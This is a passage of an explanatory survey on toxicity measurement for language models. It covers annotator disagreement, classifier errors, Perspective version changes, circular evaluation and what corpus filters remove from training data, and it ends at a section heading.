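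The classifier trained on LGBTQ raters' labels did best of the four on HateCheck and worst on Civil Comments. The two test sets differ in their annotators as well as their text, so a ranking of classifiers depends partly on whose labels they are tested against. One group's labels also can't replace another's. Compared with the control classifier, the one trained on African American raters' labels was less likely to score harmless sentences above toxic ones when they contained "Muslim", but more likely to when they contained "gay" or "queer".

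A much larger survey found wider differences. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) collected ratings from 17,280 people in the US on 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five ratings per comment. With other traits held constant, LGBTQ+ people had 1.64 times the odds of other people of rating a comment at least "moderately toxic". The odds were 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of online abuse as for those who had not. People who had witnessed such abuse had 0.78 times the odds of those who had not, perhaps because they had grown used to it. There was no significant difference between men and women or between conservatives and liberals.

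Kumar and colleagues found a far larger LGBTQ effect than Goyal and colleagues did. The two studies used different comments, but they also selected raters differently. Goyal and colleagues required raters to answer at least 75% of screening questions correctly, and showed them an explanation whenever they got one wrong. Kumar and colleagues checked only that participants were paying attention. The explanations may have taught raters to apply the definition properly, or the screening may have selected people who already agreed with whoever wrote the answers. Either would make the groups' ratings more similar.

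At least one of the five raters disagreed with the others on 85% of the comments in the survey. That figure overstates disagreement about ordinary text, because Kumar and colleagues included more comments from the ranges of Perspective scores where a pilot had found the most disagreement.

With five raters, it is hard to tell whether a split reflects disagreement among the public or just which five people were picked. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) reduced that uncertainty in *DICES Dataset* by having 123 people in the US each rate all 350 conversations in one of their collections. In each conversation, a person tries to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor-quality work, which left 104 ratings per conversation. The raters judged safety, which is a broader concept than toxicity. A reply counts as unsafe for a rater who answers "yes" to any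 of 16 questions about matters such as harmful content, bias and misinformation.

The crowd's majority verdict differed from the in-house safety experts' verdict on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% the reverse was true. Adding more raters of the same kind would do little to close that gap. A developer who replaced the experts with the crowd would get a considerably more permissive standard.

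### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Annotators also contradict themselves when they misclick, lose concentration or waver over a borderline case, and disagreement on a panel may reflect only this. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) separated this inconsistency from settled opinion by looking at annotators who had unknowingly labelled the same comment twice. Jigsaw's public data contains about 100,000 such repeats.

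Let *p* be the chance that a label differs from the one the annotator would usually give. With two possible labels, annotators contradict themselves when exactly one of their two answers is a slip, so the rate of self-contradiction *r* gives *p*:

$$r = 2p(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

Where 55% to 60% of annotators had called a comment toxic, annotators contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which makes *p* about 0.18. If *q* is the observed share of "toxic" labels, the share of annotators who would usually choose "toxic" is

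$$q^{*} = \frac{q-p}{1-2p}$$

For a comment that 60% of annotators called toxic, removing the slips raises the share to about 65%, so about a third of annotators still disagree with the majority.

Gordon and colleagues then graded a classifier, based on a popular design from Jigsaw's public competition, against these corrected individual opinions instead of the merged labels. Its AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726. A hypothetical classifier that always predicted the majority label would score a perfect 1 against the merged labels, but only 0.734 against the individual opinions. The real classifier is therefore already close to the ceiling, and a better design could hardly improve its score against individual opinions. The ceiling is much higher when people mostly agree. In an image-recognition task, the hypothetical classifier agreed with 91% of the corrected labels.

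These figures also roughly indicate how much of the disagreement is noise. Without the correction for slips, the imaginary classifier scores 0.697, so the correction recovers about an eighth of its shortfall from 1. An alternative method, which estimates slips from patterns across annotators, recovers about a third. The true share could be higher, because in a check on people who had labelled the same comment at least three times, the correction closed only about a third of the gap between their single answers and their usual ones. Still, by both estimates, most of the shortfall comes from stable disagreement.

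### Should developers remove the disagreement or keep it?

The best argument for trying to reduce stable disagreement is that it isn't always informed. An annotator who misunderstands the task will misunderstand it every time. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) trained a model of each DICES annotator's judgements and found that some annotators were rating the whole conversation, although they had been asked to rate only the chatbot's last reply. The correction for slips would treat their answers as settled opinion, but clearer instructions could fix the problem. In the 2019 experiment described in the previous section, telling annotators a tweet's likely dialect also changed many of their answers.

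Some settled opinions arguably shouldn't count either. A developer who wants to remove racist text has little reason to average in the views of people who deny that racial inequality exists, and *Annotators with Attitudes* shows that such views strongly affect the labels. A developer who uses a written policy and trained raters at least chooses a standard openly, so others can criticise it.

Instructions don't always make annotators agree, though. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement. They also cite a study of a popular Reddit forum, where experienced moderators disagreed with each other on 29% of removed posts.

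The best argument for keeping disagreement rests on the definition of toxicity. Perspective's published definition refers to comments that are likely to make people leave a discussion. If a comment drives away only gay readers, a split panel has measured its effect correctly, and any single label misdescribes it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* supports keeping disagreement too, because it also found systematic differences between demographic groups that a majority vote would hide.

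Excluding careless raters can also exclude sincere opinions. Aroyo and colleagues excluded raters for several reasons, one of which was giving every conversation the same label. Inattentive raters do that, but so would someone who sincerely thought that nothing the chatbot wrote was unsafe. Such people may not be rare, since 30% of the participants in Kumar and colleagues' survey would not have removed any comment they saw. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from rater error needs more work.

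What toxicity labels record depends on what the raters were asked. Better instructions can help settle whether a text breaks a written rule, but if the question is how readers will react, differences between readers are part of the answer. Jigsaw's instructions combined the two questions by letting raters call a comment toxic either because it was rude or because it might make someone leave the discussion. Disagreement in those labels therefore can't be dismissed as error, but not all of it reflects differences in how people react.

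### Predicting a distribution or choosing a jury

One way to keep the disagreement is to train a classifier to predict what share of raters would call a text toxic. Perspective already comes close to this, because Jigsaw trains it on the fraction of raters who chose a toxic label. But a corpus filter must keep or drop each document, and its threshold determines how large a minority is needed to remove one. A threshold of 0.25 would remove the post in the opening example whichever of the two panels rated it. It would also remove a text that only the most traditional quarter of raters object to, for instance because it contains swearing.

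*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer decide whose objections count. Its model predicts how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new text. The developer specifies a jury of 12, for example six women and six men split evenly between four racial groups. The software repeatedly draws annotators who fit the description and combines their predicted ratings into a verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict, which in the opening example is replacing three outsiders.

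The model predicts individuals' ratings because ratings vary widely within groups. On a scale from 0 to 4, a standard classifier's predictions missed individual annotators' ratings by 0.90 on average. Adding information about the annotators' groups cut the error to 0.81, and adding their rating histories cut it to 0.61. Group membership alone accounted for about a third of the improvement. The standard classifier was least accurate for Black annotators, with an error of 1.12, which the full model cut to 0.65.

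Kumar and colleagues likewise found that a personal threshold for Perspective matched people's ratings much better than a threshold for their age group or religion. Their comparison is weaker evidence because they fitted each personal threshold to about 20 ratings from one participant, and a threshold fitted to so few ratings will match them well even if people hardly differ.

The method doesn't specify who should sit on the jury. Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries, and in the 16 usable designs the non-White share was 2.9 times that among the dataset's annotators, 74% of whom were White. The new juries changed 14% of the classifications, so the choice of jurors matters, but there is no neutral panel to show whether the moderators' juries were better. Jurors could be drawn from the people a text targets, but somebody must first decide who those people are, and a long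 web page may mention several groups whose members disagree.

A developer who uses Perspective or another existing classifier has also chosen a panel, usually without knowing who was on it.

### Can language models stand in for particular groups?

Recruiting a suitable panel for every kind of text would be expensive, so researchers have tested whether language models can provide the labels instead. *AltRA-Test* (2026) examines whether a model's labels preserve what a pool of human annotators agrees on. On the 350 DICES conversations, Gemma-3-12B, Gemini-3.1-Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 passed when compared with the whole pool. Only Gemma-3-12B also passed separately for each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three models failed for Latinx raters.

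A test on the whole pool can therefore miss a poor fit with one group, just as a majority vote can. However, the result is based on only 22 Latinx raters. Aroyo and colleagues also found that, by one measure, Latinx raters agreed with each other more than raters in other racial groups did, which may make them harder for a model to match.

Prompting a model to imitate a particular group is not a reliable fix. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reports that such prompts help with some groups and hurt with others. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that adding more attributes to the description in the prompt can reduce agreement with human raters. *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (2026) tested automatic prompt improvement and ways of combining several predictions, but performance differed between the simulated groups under every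 method.

Stereotyping is a plausible cause. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), five models wrote self-descriptions as members of various groups. Within the Hispanic and Middle Eastern groups, the descriptions were more alike than within other groups, and they used more words that mark group identity. Up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic characters were not in English, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial group. The study did not test toxicity ratings, but a model that stereotypes a group is unlikely to reproduce the disagreements within it, so a developer who wants to know how Latinx readers would judge a text still needs to ask some of them.

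## How can a change of measure reverse a comparison between models?

A toxicity classifier that wrongly flags some harmless text can still rank two models correctly if it makes the same errors on both. The ranking becomes unreliable when the models write different kinds of text and the classifier wrongly flags one kind more often. Models trained on different data mixtures are likely to differ in this way, because a mixture with more forum posts, song lyrics or German web pages teaches a model to write more like them.

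### Errors that differ between models

Let *p* be the share of a model's outputs that are truly toxic, by whatever standard the researcher has in mind. The classifier flags a share TPR of those outputs (the true positive rate) and a share FPR of the harmless ones (the false positive rate). The rate it measures is

$$m = p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}$$

If models A and B have the same TPR and the same FPR, the difference between their measured rates is

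$$m_A - m_B = (p_A - p_B)(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$$

The classifier then understates the gap but ranks the models correctly, as long as it flags toxic text more often than harmless text. Now suppose model B writes more African American English (AAE), so the classifier flags more of B's harmless outputs.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly toxic outputs (*p*) | 4% | 3% |
| Toxic outputs that the classifier flags (TPR) | 80% | 80% |
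| Harmless outputs that the classifier flags (FPR) | 2% | 5% |
| Measured rate (*m*) | 5.1% | 7.3% |

Model B is less toxic but has a higher measured toxicity rate, and about two thirds of its flagged outputs are harmless. False positives have a large effect on the measured rate because nearly everything the model writes is harmless. Raising B's false positive rate by one percentage point adds almost one point to its measured rate, while raising its true toxicity by one point adds only 0.75 points.

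A much smaller difference would also reverse the order, since B measures worse than A once B's false positive rate passes 2.8%. In one of the tweet collections that Sap and colleagues studied, a classifier wrongly flagged AAE nearly six times as often as White-aligned English. Suppose a classifier flags 2% of harmless White-aligned text and 12% of harmless AAE, and model A writes no AAE. Model B's false positive rate then passes 2.8% when AAE makes up about 8% of its harmless text. The ratio may be lower in ordinary text, and B would then have to write more AAE to reverse the order.

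Missed abuse can mislead in the opposite direction. If 5% of a third model's outputs are toxic but half of those are polite insinuations that the classifier misses, a classifier with a 2% false positive rate will flag about 4.4% of the model's outputs, making it look less toxic than model A when it is more toxic.

Translation can test for unequal errors because it changes the language but keeps the message much the same. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Bias*, found that Perspective scores German text as markedly more toxic than text in other languages. On average, a moderator relying on Perspective would act against four times as many tweets and users in German as in English translation. A translator can soften an insult, but the result held across various translations, topics and data sources. A developer who adds German text to a data mixture could therefore see measured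 toxicity rise even if the German pages are no more abusive than the English ones.

### Averages and worst cases

Two researchers can use a perfect classifier on the same models and still disagree about which is more toxic if they use different measures. Suppose model A writes a toxic continuation 2% of the time, whatever the prompt, while model B does so 30% of the time on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest. On average, 2% of A's continuations and 3% of B's are toxic, so B is more toxic by this measure. The standard metric, probability of toxicity, is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 25. By that measure A is more toxic, at 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%, compared with about 10% for B, which produces toxic continuations on only a tenth of the prompts.

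The order depends on how many continuations the researcher samples for each prompt:

| Continuations per prompt | A: prompts with at least one toxic | B: prompts with at least one toxic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 6.6% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 7.6% |
| 25 | 39.7% | 10.0% |

The average better indicates how much toxic text users will see if they ask once and read the answer. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation matters more if people ask repeatedly, or if a developer wants to know how widespread the problem is. B's failures may be easier to fix, since they all occur on the same tenth of the prompts.

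HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public benchmark that keeps adding new models, uses the average, called the toxic fraction, as its main toxicity metric. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, found several details of HELM's procedure that affect this number. HELM samples five continuations per prompt, but with its default settings some providers' software will probably return the same continuation five times. HELM counts identical toxic continuations once but still divides by five, so a model that repeats one toxic continuation five times scores 20% on that prompt, while a model that gives five different toxic continuations scores 100%. Part of the difference between two models' scores could therefore come from how their providers' software handles a sampling setting.

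### When the classifier changes but keeps its name

Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly without public version numbers, so two papers that both report "Perspective toxicity" may have used different classifiers. To measure the effect, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored text that other researchers had already scored, so any change in the results had to come from Perspective.

The paper first rescored RealToxicityPrompts, whose published scores date from before September 2020. In February 2023, Perspective scored 11,676 prompts as toxic, down from 21,744, a fall of 46% (the paper says 49%). About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way. The number of full sentences in the top quarter of the toxicity scale fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

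Many of the largest changes corrected obvious mistakes. The score for a prompt about Semen Padang Football Club, an Indonesian team, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one beginning "Arthropods are invertebrate animals" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Words such as "black" and "white" were common in the prompts that stopped counting as toxic, which would fit Jigsaw's efforts to make the classifier react less to identity terms. The prompts whose scores rose most contained swearwords, often inside longer words that the older version had apparently not recognised. The score for a harmless remark that somebody had made "assloads of animated shorts" rose from 0.14 to 0.60. The newer version was probably better overall, but its scores still can't be compared with the older version's.

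Rescoring also changed the order of HELM's 37 models, although HELM had been running for only about six months. In April 2023, the toxic fraction on toxic prompts changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank as a result. On expected maximum toxicity, 18 models changed score and 21 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved the furthest on toxic fraction, from 35th to 23rd place, where first place is the least toxic. text-davinci-002 fell three places although its score stayed the same.

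Small differences in score produced these large changes in rank. The toxic fraction of text-curie-001 fell only from 0.107 to 0.090, and after rescoring, the models from 17th to 34th place all lay between 0.083 and 0.101. With about 1,000 prompts, chance alone would give each figure a standard error of roughly 0.004 to 0.009, depending on how similar the continuations to the same prompt are. Many of these ranks were therefore never reliable. The least toxic models, mostly from the company Cohere, stayed near the top. A ranking can evidently remain stable under a new version of the classifier where the gaps between scores are wide, but the gaps in the middle of HELM's table were narrow.

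The danger is greater when a researcher scores a new method but copies older methods' scores from earlier papers. UDDIA is a detoxification method that adjusts a model's output during generation. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same UDDIA outputs a few months after publication, and their expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236. Welbl and colleagues reduced expected maximum toxicity on non-toxic prompts from 0.47 to 0.40 by removing the 15% of their training documents with the highest toxicity scores. The comparison is rough because the models differed, but retraining Perspective appears to have lowered scores by about as much as a real intervention does. Some methods' scores also fell more than others', so relative to the other methods, UDDIA looked more toxic than before and DAPT, which trains a model further on non-toxic text, looked less toxic.

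A researcher who rescores every output can still mix versions of Perspective by accident, because the benchmark reports results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. Researchers usually kept the prompts' published labels, which came from an older version, so the "toxic" group still included the prompts about the football club and the arthropods, which are unlikely to provoke abuse. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts as well, so that a single version scored everything, the models' measured toxicity rose, especially on toxic prompts.

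### Thresholds and the dispute over calibration

Researchers who use a single version of a classifier still have to decide what score counts as toxic, and this choice can also change which of two models ranks as more toxic. Suppose 6% of model A's outputs score 0.9. Only 3% of model B's outputs score that high, but another 8% are mildly crude and score 0.6. All other outputs score close to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the measured toxicity rate is 6% for A and 11% for B. Raising the threshold to 0.8 leaves A's rate at 6% but lowers B's to 3%.

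RealToxicityPrompts uses a toxicity threshold of 0.5, but Hartmann and colleagues found that other work uses thresholds such as 0.7, often without explaining the choice, and that some work doesn't report its threshold. Jigsaw gave guidance on thresholds, but these had been validated only for particular collections and tasks. Reporting the average score avoids the need to choose a threshold, but many slightly raised scores can then outweigh a few very high ones.

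Researchers disagree about what the scores mean, which makes a threshold harder to choose. Welbl and colleagues describe Perspective's scores as calibrated probabilities that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues call them uncalibrated because they don't match the prevalence of toxic text, its severity, or the agreement among annotators.

Specifying which texts the scores are calibrated for resolves part of this dispute. Scores are calibrated for a collection if, for example, 70% of the texts in it that score 0.7 are toxic. Perspective's scores could be calibrated for the half-toxic dataset that Jigsaw used to normalise them, but not for any other collection. Welbl and colleagues had people rate outputs from their standard model, and the raters were more likely to call a text toxic if Perspective had scored it higher. This supports using the scores to rank texts, but it doesn't establish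 that 70% of texts scoring 0.7 are toxic. For real corpora, Hartmann and colleagues have the better case, which the earlier test on British election tweets also supports.

Poorly calibrated scores can still rank two models correctly. If the models' toxic outputs get similar scores, and so do their harmless outputs, then TPR and FPR are the same for both at any threshold, and the measured rates will be in the right order even if the scores are far too high. Calibration that holds only on average, however, does not ensure a correct ranking. Suppose half the texts scoring 0.5 in a collection are in AAE, and 30% of these are toxic, compared with 70% of the others. The score is calibrated for the collection as a whole, but it overstates the toxicity of a model that writes mostly AAE and understates that of a model that writes none. A fair comparison therefore needs scores that relate to toxicity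 in the same way for each model's text.

### Filtering and grading with the same classifier

Welbl and colleagues filtered with Perspective and then graded with it. This is circular evaluation, which can hide the toxicity that the classifier misses. For example, if 4% of the documents in a corpus are toxic, a classifier with model A's error rates from the first example flags 5.1% of the documents. After the developer removes them, the same classifier finds no toxic documents, but about 0.8% of the remaining documents are toxic because the classifier catches only 80% of toxic text.

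The filter still reduced the true toxic share by almost four fifths. A second classifier with the same error rates, but unrelated errors, would report a rate of about 2.7%, mostly false positives, so the filter would appear to have only roughly halved toxicity. A smaller improvement under a second classifier therefore doesn't prove that a method failed. The ranking of competing methods is more informative, especially when only one of them used the grading classifier.

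*IF-GUIDE* contains such a comparison, from experiments that trained small language models on a billion tokens of web text. The filtering baseline substituted clean text for every document that scored above 0.25 on Detoxify. Two other baselines do not change the training data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the finished model further on pairs of answers so that it favours the one people preferred, and reward-augmented decoding (RAD) uses a separate model to steer each word choice away from toxic text.

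IF-Guide uses influence functions, which estimate how much each piece of training data raises the chance of a given output. It selects tokens that make toxic completions, but not harmless ones, more likely, up to a limit of 2% of all training tokens. During training, it penalises the model for predicting these tokens. The researchers used Detoxify to choose the toxic and harmless example completions, so IF-Guide also depends on the classifier used for grading.

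They graded the models with Detoxify, then graded implicit toxicity with a classifier trained on ToxiGen. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which at least one of Pythia-1B's 25 continuations was toxic.

| Method | Detoxify, all prompts | Detoxify, toxic prompts | Detoxify, non-toxic prompts | ToxiGen classifier, all prompts | ToxiGen classifier, toxic prompts | ToxiGen classifier, non-toxic prompts |
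|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 84.8 | 33.5 | 56.3 | 77.5 | 35.1 |
| Filtering with Detoxify | 35.7 | 51.3 | 20.1 | 41.0 | 54.2 | 27.7 |
| DPO | 43.3 | 69.2 | 17.4 | 40.6 | 59.5 | 21.7 |
| RAD | 13.8 | 25.4 | 2.2 | 27.8 | 39.8 | 15.7 |
| IF-Guide | 6.5 | 10.1 | 2.9 | 23.0 | 30.5 | 15.4 |

Filtering beats DPO by almost eight percentage points across all prompts under Detoxify, but the two are practically tied under the ToxiGen classifier. DPO cuts the rate by slightly more than a quarter under either classifier, while the reduction from filtering shrinks from 40% to 27%. Circular evaluation would produce this pattern, but it can't be the whole explanation, because RAD does not use Detoxify and its reduction also shrinks, from 77% to 51%. Implicit toxicity may also be harder to remove than swearing and open insults.

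The choice of prompts also affects the comparison. Half of the prompts in this test were toxic. Filtering does better than DPO on those, but DPO does better on the non-toxic prompts under both classifiers. If fewer than about 13% of the prompts were toxic, DPO would beat filtering overall even under Detoxify. A developer whose users rarely write anything toxic could therefore draw the opposite conclusion from the same experiment.

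IF-Guide ranks first under both classifiers across all prompts, but it cuts the rate by a factor of nine under Detoxify and only 2.4 under the ToxiGen classifier. The method also made Pythia-1B worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 18.7 to 22.2. *IF-GUIDE* measures this decline only on passages with toxicity scores below 0.25. If the method mainly damaged the model's handling of harmless text that classifiers wrongly flag, such as AAE, the test would miss most of the damage.

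Hartmann and colleagues argue that the circularity often extends beyond using Perspective both to filter data and to test models. Researchers also used its scores as training labels, for instance to build DExperts, which combines a model trained on non-toxic text with another trained on toxic text. They then evaluated the resulting models with Perspective. A model that has learned Perspective's errors gets a good score, and the experiment cannot reveal those errors.

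### A ranking that held under four classifiers

Changing the classifier does not always change the conclusion. In *Dr. Post-Training*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the language model GPT-Neo-2.7B to write non-toxic continuations of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. In the standard method, PPO, the model writes continuations, a classifier rewards the non-toxic ones, and training makes similar continuations more likely. Three alternatives first drop the continuations that would probably push the model in the wrong direction. These alternatives differ in how often they select continuations and in whether all layers learn from the same ones.

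Hu and colleagues scored the finished models with four classifiers. When they chose the continuations by their estimated effect on the expected reward, all three alternatives had far lower toxicity scores than standard PPO under every classifier. One of them cut the average score from 6.98% to 0.74% under the main classifier, from 0.85% to 0.07% under a second and from 0.20% to 0.01% under a third. When they chose the continuations by their effect on PPO's training loss instead, the advantage largely disappeared under all four classifiers.

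The four classifiers are not independent tests, however. Two of them, toxic-bert and a RoBERTa model, were trained on Jigsaw's toxic-comment data and could easily share its errors. The third supplied the reward, so every method had trained the model to get a good score from it. The fourth, which Hu and colleagues used for their main results, was trained on other data, but it is designed to detect offensive Danish text, according to the Alexandra Institute's *Danish ELECTRA for hate speech (offensive language) detection*. The institute's *Hate Speech Detection* lists its training data as Facebook comments and defines "offensive" as containing profanity or insult. Hu and colleagues followed earlier work in applying the classifier to English text, which may be why it gave standard PPO a toxicity score eight times as high as toxic-bert did.

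The result is still convincing because the gap is so large. For the order to be wrong, nearly all the toxicity measured under standard PPO would have to be false positives, or the classifiers would have to miss most of the toxic text that the alternatives produce. Both are unlikely, since the Danish classifier and the two trained on Jigsaw's data all show a roughly tenfold difference. The smaller differences among the alternatives are less certain. On the main classifier, the alternative that selects continuations least often had a toxicity score at least twice that of the other two, but on the two classifiers trained on Jigsaw's data, all three scored within noise of each other.

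All the methods also started from the same model and used the same training prompts, so the harmless text they produced was probably similar in dialect and subject. This makes equal false positive rates a reasonable assumption. That assumption is much weaker for two models pretrained on different data mixtures, especially if a toxicity filter has removed more of one dialect than another.

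## What do different toxicity filters remove from a training corpus?

Toxicity filters remove a lot of harmless text along with the abuse, and different filters remove different harmless text. Researchers have mostly studied this by running filters over web pages and counting what they remove by dialect, gender or region. These counts clearly show that filters differ, but they are weaker evidence that a filter is unfair, because the pages it removes about a group may be ordinary writing, pornography or attacks on that group.

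### The word list behind C4

The developers of C4 dropped every web page that contained a word from a list originally meant to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version that skipped this step. They sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, which held 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other clusters covered science, medicine, law and politics.

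Pages that named a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that named a race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual, including some that discussed same-sex marriage. Because the sample was so small, either percentage could be off by more than ten points.

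The list also removed 42% of the pages that a dialect model labelled as African American English (AAE) and 32% of those it labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it labelled as White-aligned English. The model was trained on tweets and works poorly on web pages. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native AAE speakers with training in linguistics to read C4 pages that the same model had labelled AAE. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages that the model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms and artists' names. If 45% of the labelled pages really were in AAE, the list could have removed anywhere from none to 93% of the real AAE pages and still have removed 42% of the labelled pages overall.

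Grammar gives better evidence that the list removes the dialect itself. Deas and colleagues ran a detector for 17 grammatical features of AAE, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", and found that all of them were less common in C4 than in the version without the word list. The list also partly worked as intended, since the native speakers judged a smaller share of the pages in C4 to be stereotyped or inappropriate for a model to generate, although they hardly agreed with each other on these two questions.

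Newer filters may not treat African American English (AAE) any better. Of 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, 13 gave AAE pages lower scores than White-aligned ones. But the researchers selected the AAE pages with the same unreliable dialect model, so many may again have been lists of names. In tests on AAE texts of known origin, 11 of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of conversations than tweets or hip-hop lyrics, so how a filter treats a dialect depends partly on genre.

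A word list is also a poor check on a corpus that another word list has already filtered, as C4 was. In *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a list of possibly offensive terms marked 0.01% of C4's documents as toxic, while a classifier marked 5.75%. Of the several corpora compared, the most toxic was OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked on Reddit, according to the classifier, but a collection of academic papers according to the list. The classifier's figure for C4 may be too high, because a document counted as toxic if any one of its sentences did. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.3% of sentences would flag about 6% of nontoxic 20-sentence documents.

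### Seven filters on the same web pages

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters over the same text. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and in each sample found about 128,000 mentions of people with an entry in the database Wikidata.

Two of the filters were word lists: the one used for C4, and a list of slurs called Hatebase. Three were classifiers: Perspective, profanity-check, and a fast classifier that Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments for *Dolma*, an open corpus of three trillion tokens. The other two were quality filters, which keep pages that resemble either Wikipedia or OpenWebText. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" includes members of minorities in Western countries, such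 as African Americans.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Hatebase | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Perspective | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Dolma classifier | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| profanity-check | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Wikipedia quality filter | 12.7 | 15.1 | 11.2 | 17.2 |
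| OpenWebText quality filter | 33.1 | 44.6 | 33.4 | 42.6 |

The C4 word list, the Dolma classifier and profanity-check all removed mentions of women noticeably more often than mentions of men. Perspective's gap between Western women and Western men is only four or five mentions per sample, which could easily be chance. The quality filters removed mentions of men more often.

Pornography explains part of the gap. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and classifiers removed, but it was not among the five most common before filtering. For men, filtering hardly changed the most common occupations. A developer who wants to exclude pornography would expect to lose these mentions of women and might not consider the loss an error.

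Some of the other removals were probably errors. The C4 list's most frequent matches included "dick", which is also a man's first name. Hatebase's included "slave" and "married to", which are common in ordinary history and biography.

The choice of classifier changed which sentences were removed. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and the Dolma classifier 2,649. Perspective's low count partly reflects the threshold of 0.8 that Stranisci and Hardmeier chose for it. Profanity-check flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective flagged, but only 35.8%, or about 950, of those that the Dolma classifier flagged. These 950 sentences were a quarter of all those flagged by profanity-check, the Dolma classifier or both. A developer who switched between these two classifiers would remove a similar amount of text, but mostly different sentences.

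The quality filters left most of the flagged text in place. The Wikipedia filter kept 90.5% of flagged sentences according to a table in the paper, or 93.5% according to its text. Both figures are higher than the 85% of all sentences it kept, so flagged sentences made up a slightly larger share of the corpus after filtering. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of the flagged ones, which made flagged text about a quarter more concentrated. Simple quality filters like these therefore can't replace toxicity filters.

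### An audit of filters and guardrail models

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared filters with guardrail models. The filters were the C4 word list, Hatebase, the Dolma classifier, and HateBERT, a language model further trained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. The guardrail models were Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which came from academic research.

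Cohen's kappa measures how well two filters agree, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well, at 0.60, but Llama Guard reached only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. The C4 word list agreed with MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard more than Llama Guard did, at 0.50 with each, but reached only 0.25 with Llama Guard. The other three filters agreed only weakly with each guardrail.

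The guardrails differ partly because they cover different harms. Among sentences that none of the four filters had flagged, more than two thirds of Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy, which are unrelated to toxicity. Three quarters of MD-Judge's "unsafe" verdicts, covering 2,948 sentences, concerned "representation and toxicity", though nobody checked how many of those sentences were really toxic.

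The table gives the percentage of sentences that each system flagged, by whom or what region the sentence mentions.

| Mentions of | C4 word list | Hatebase | Dolma classifier | HateBERT | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 5.7 | 23.0 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 3.5 | 20.5 | 0.1 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Men | 47.3 | 6.0 | 23.5 | 0.1 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
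| Women | 61.4 | 6.0 | 25.5 | 0.2 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Western Europe | 46.4 | 15.1 | 29.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |
| Central America | 99.3 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 0.4 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |

The C4 word list and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people at least roughly 1.5 times as often as mentions of cisgender people. They also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. However, Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged mentions of non-binary people slightly less often than mentions of men.

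### Why the audit's rates are hard to interpret

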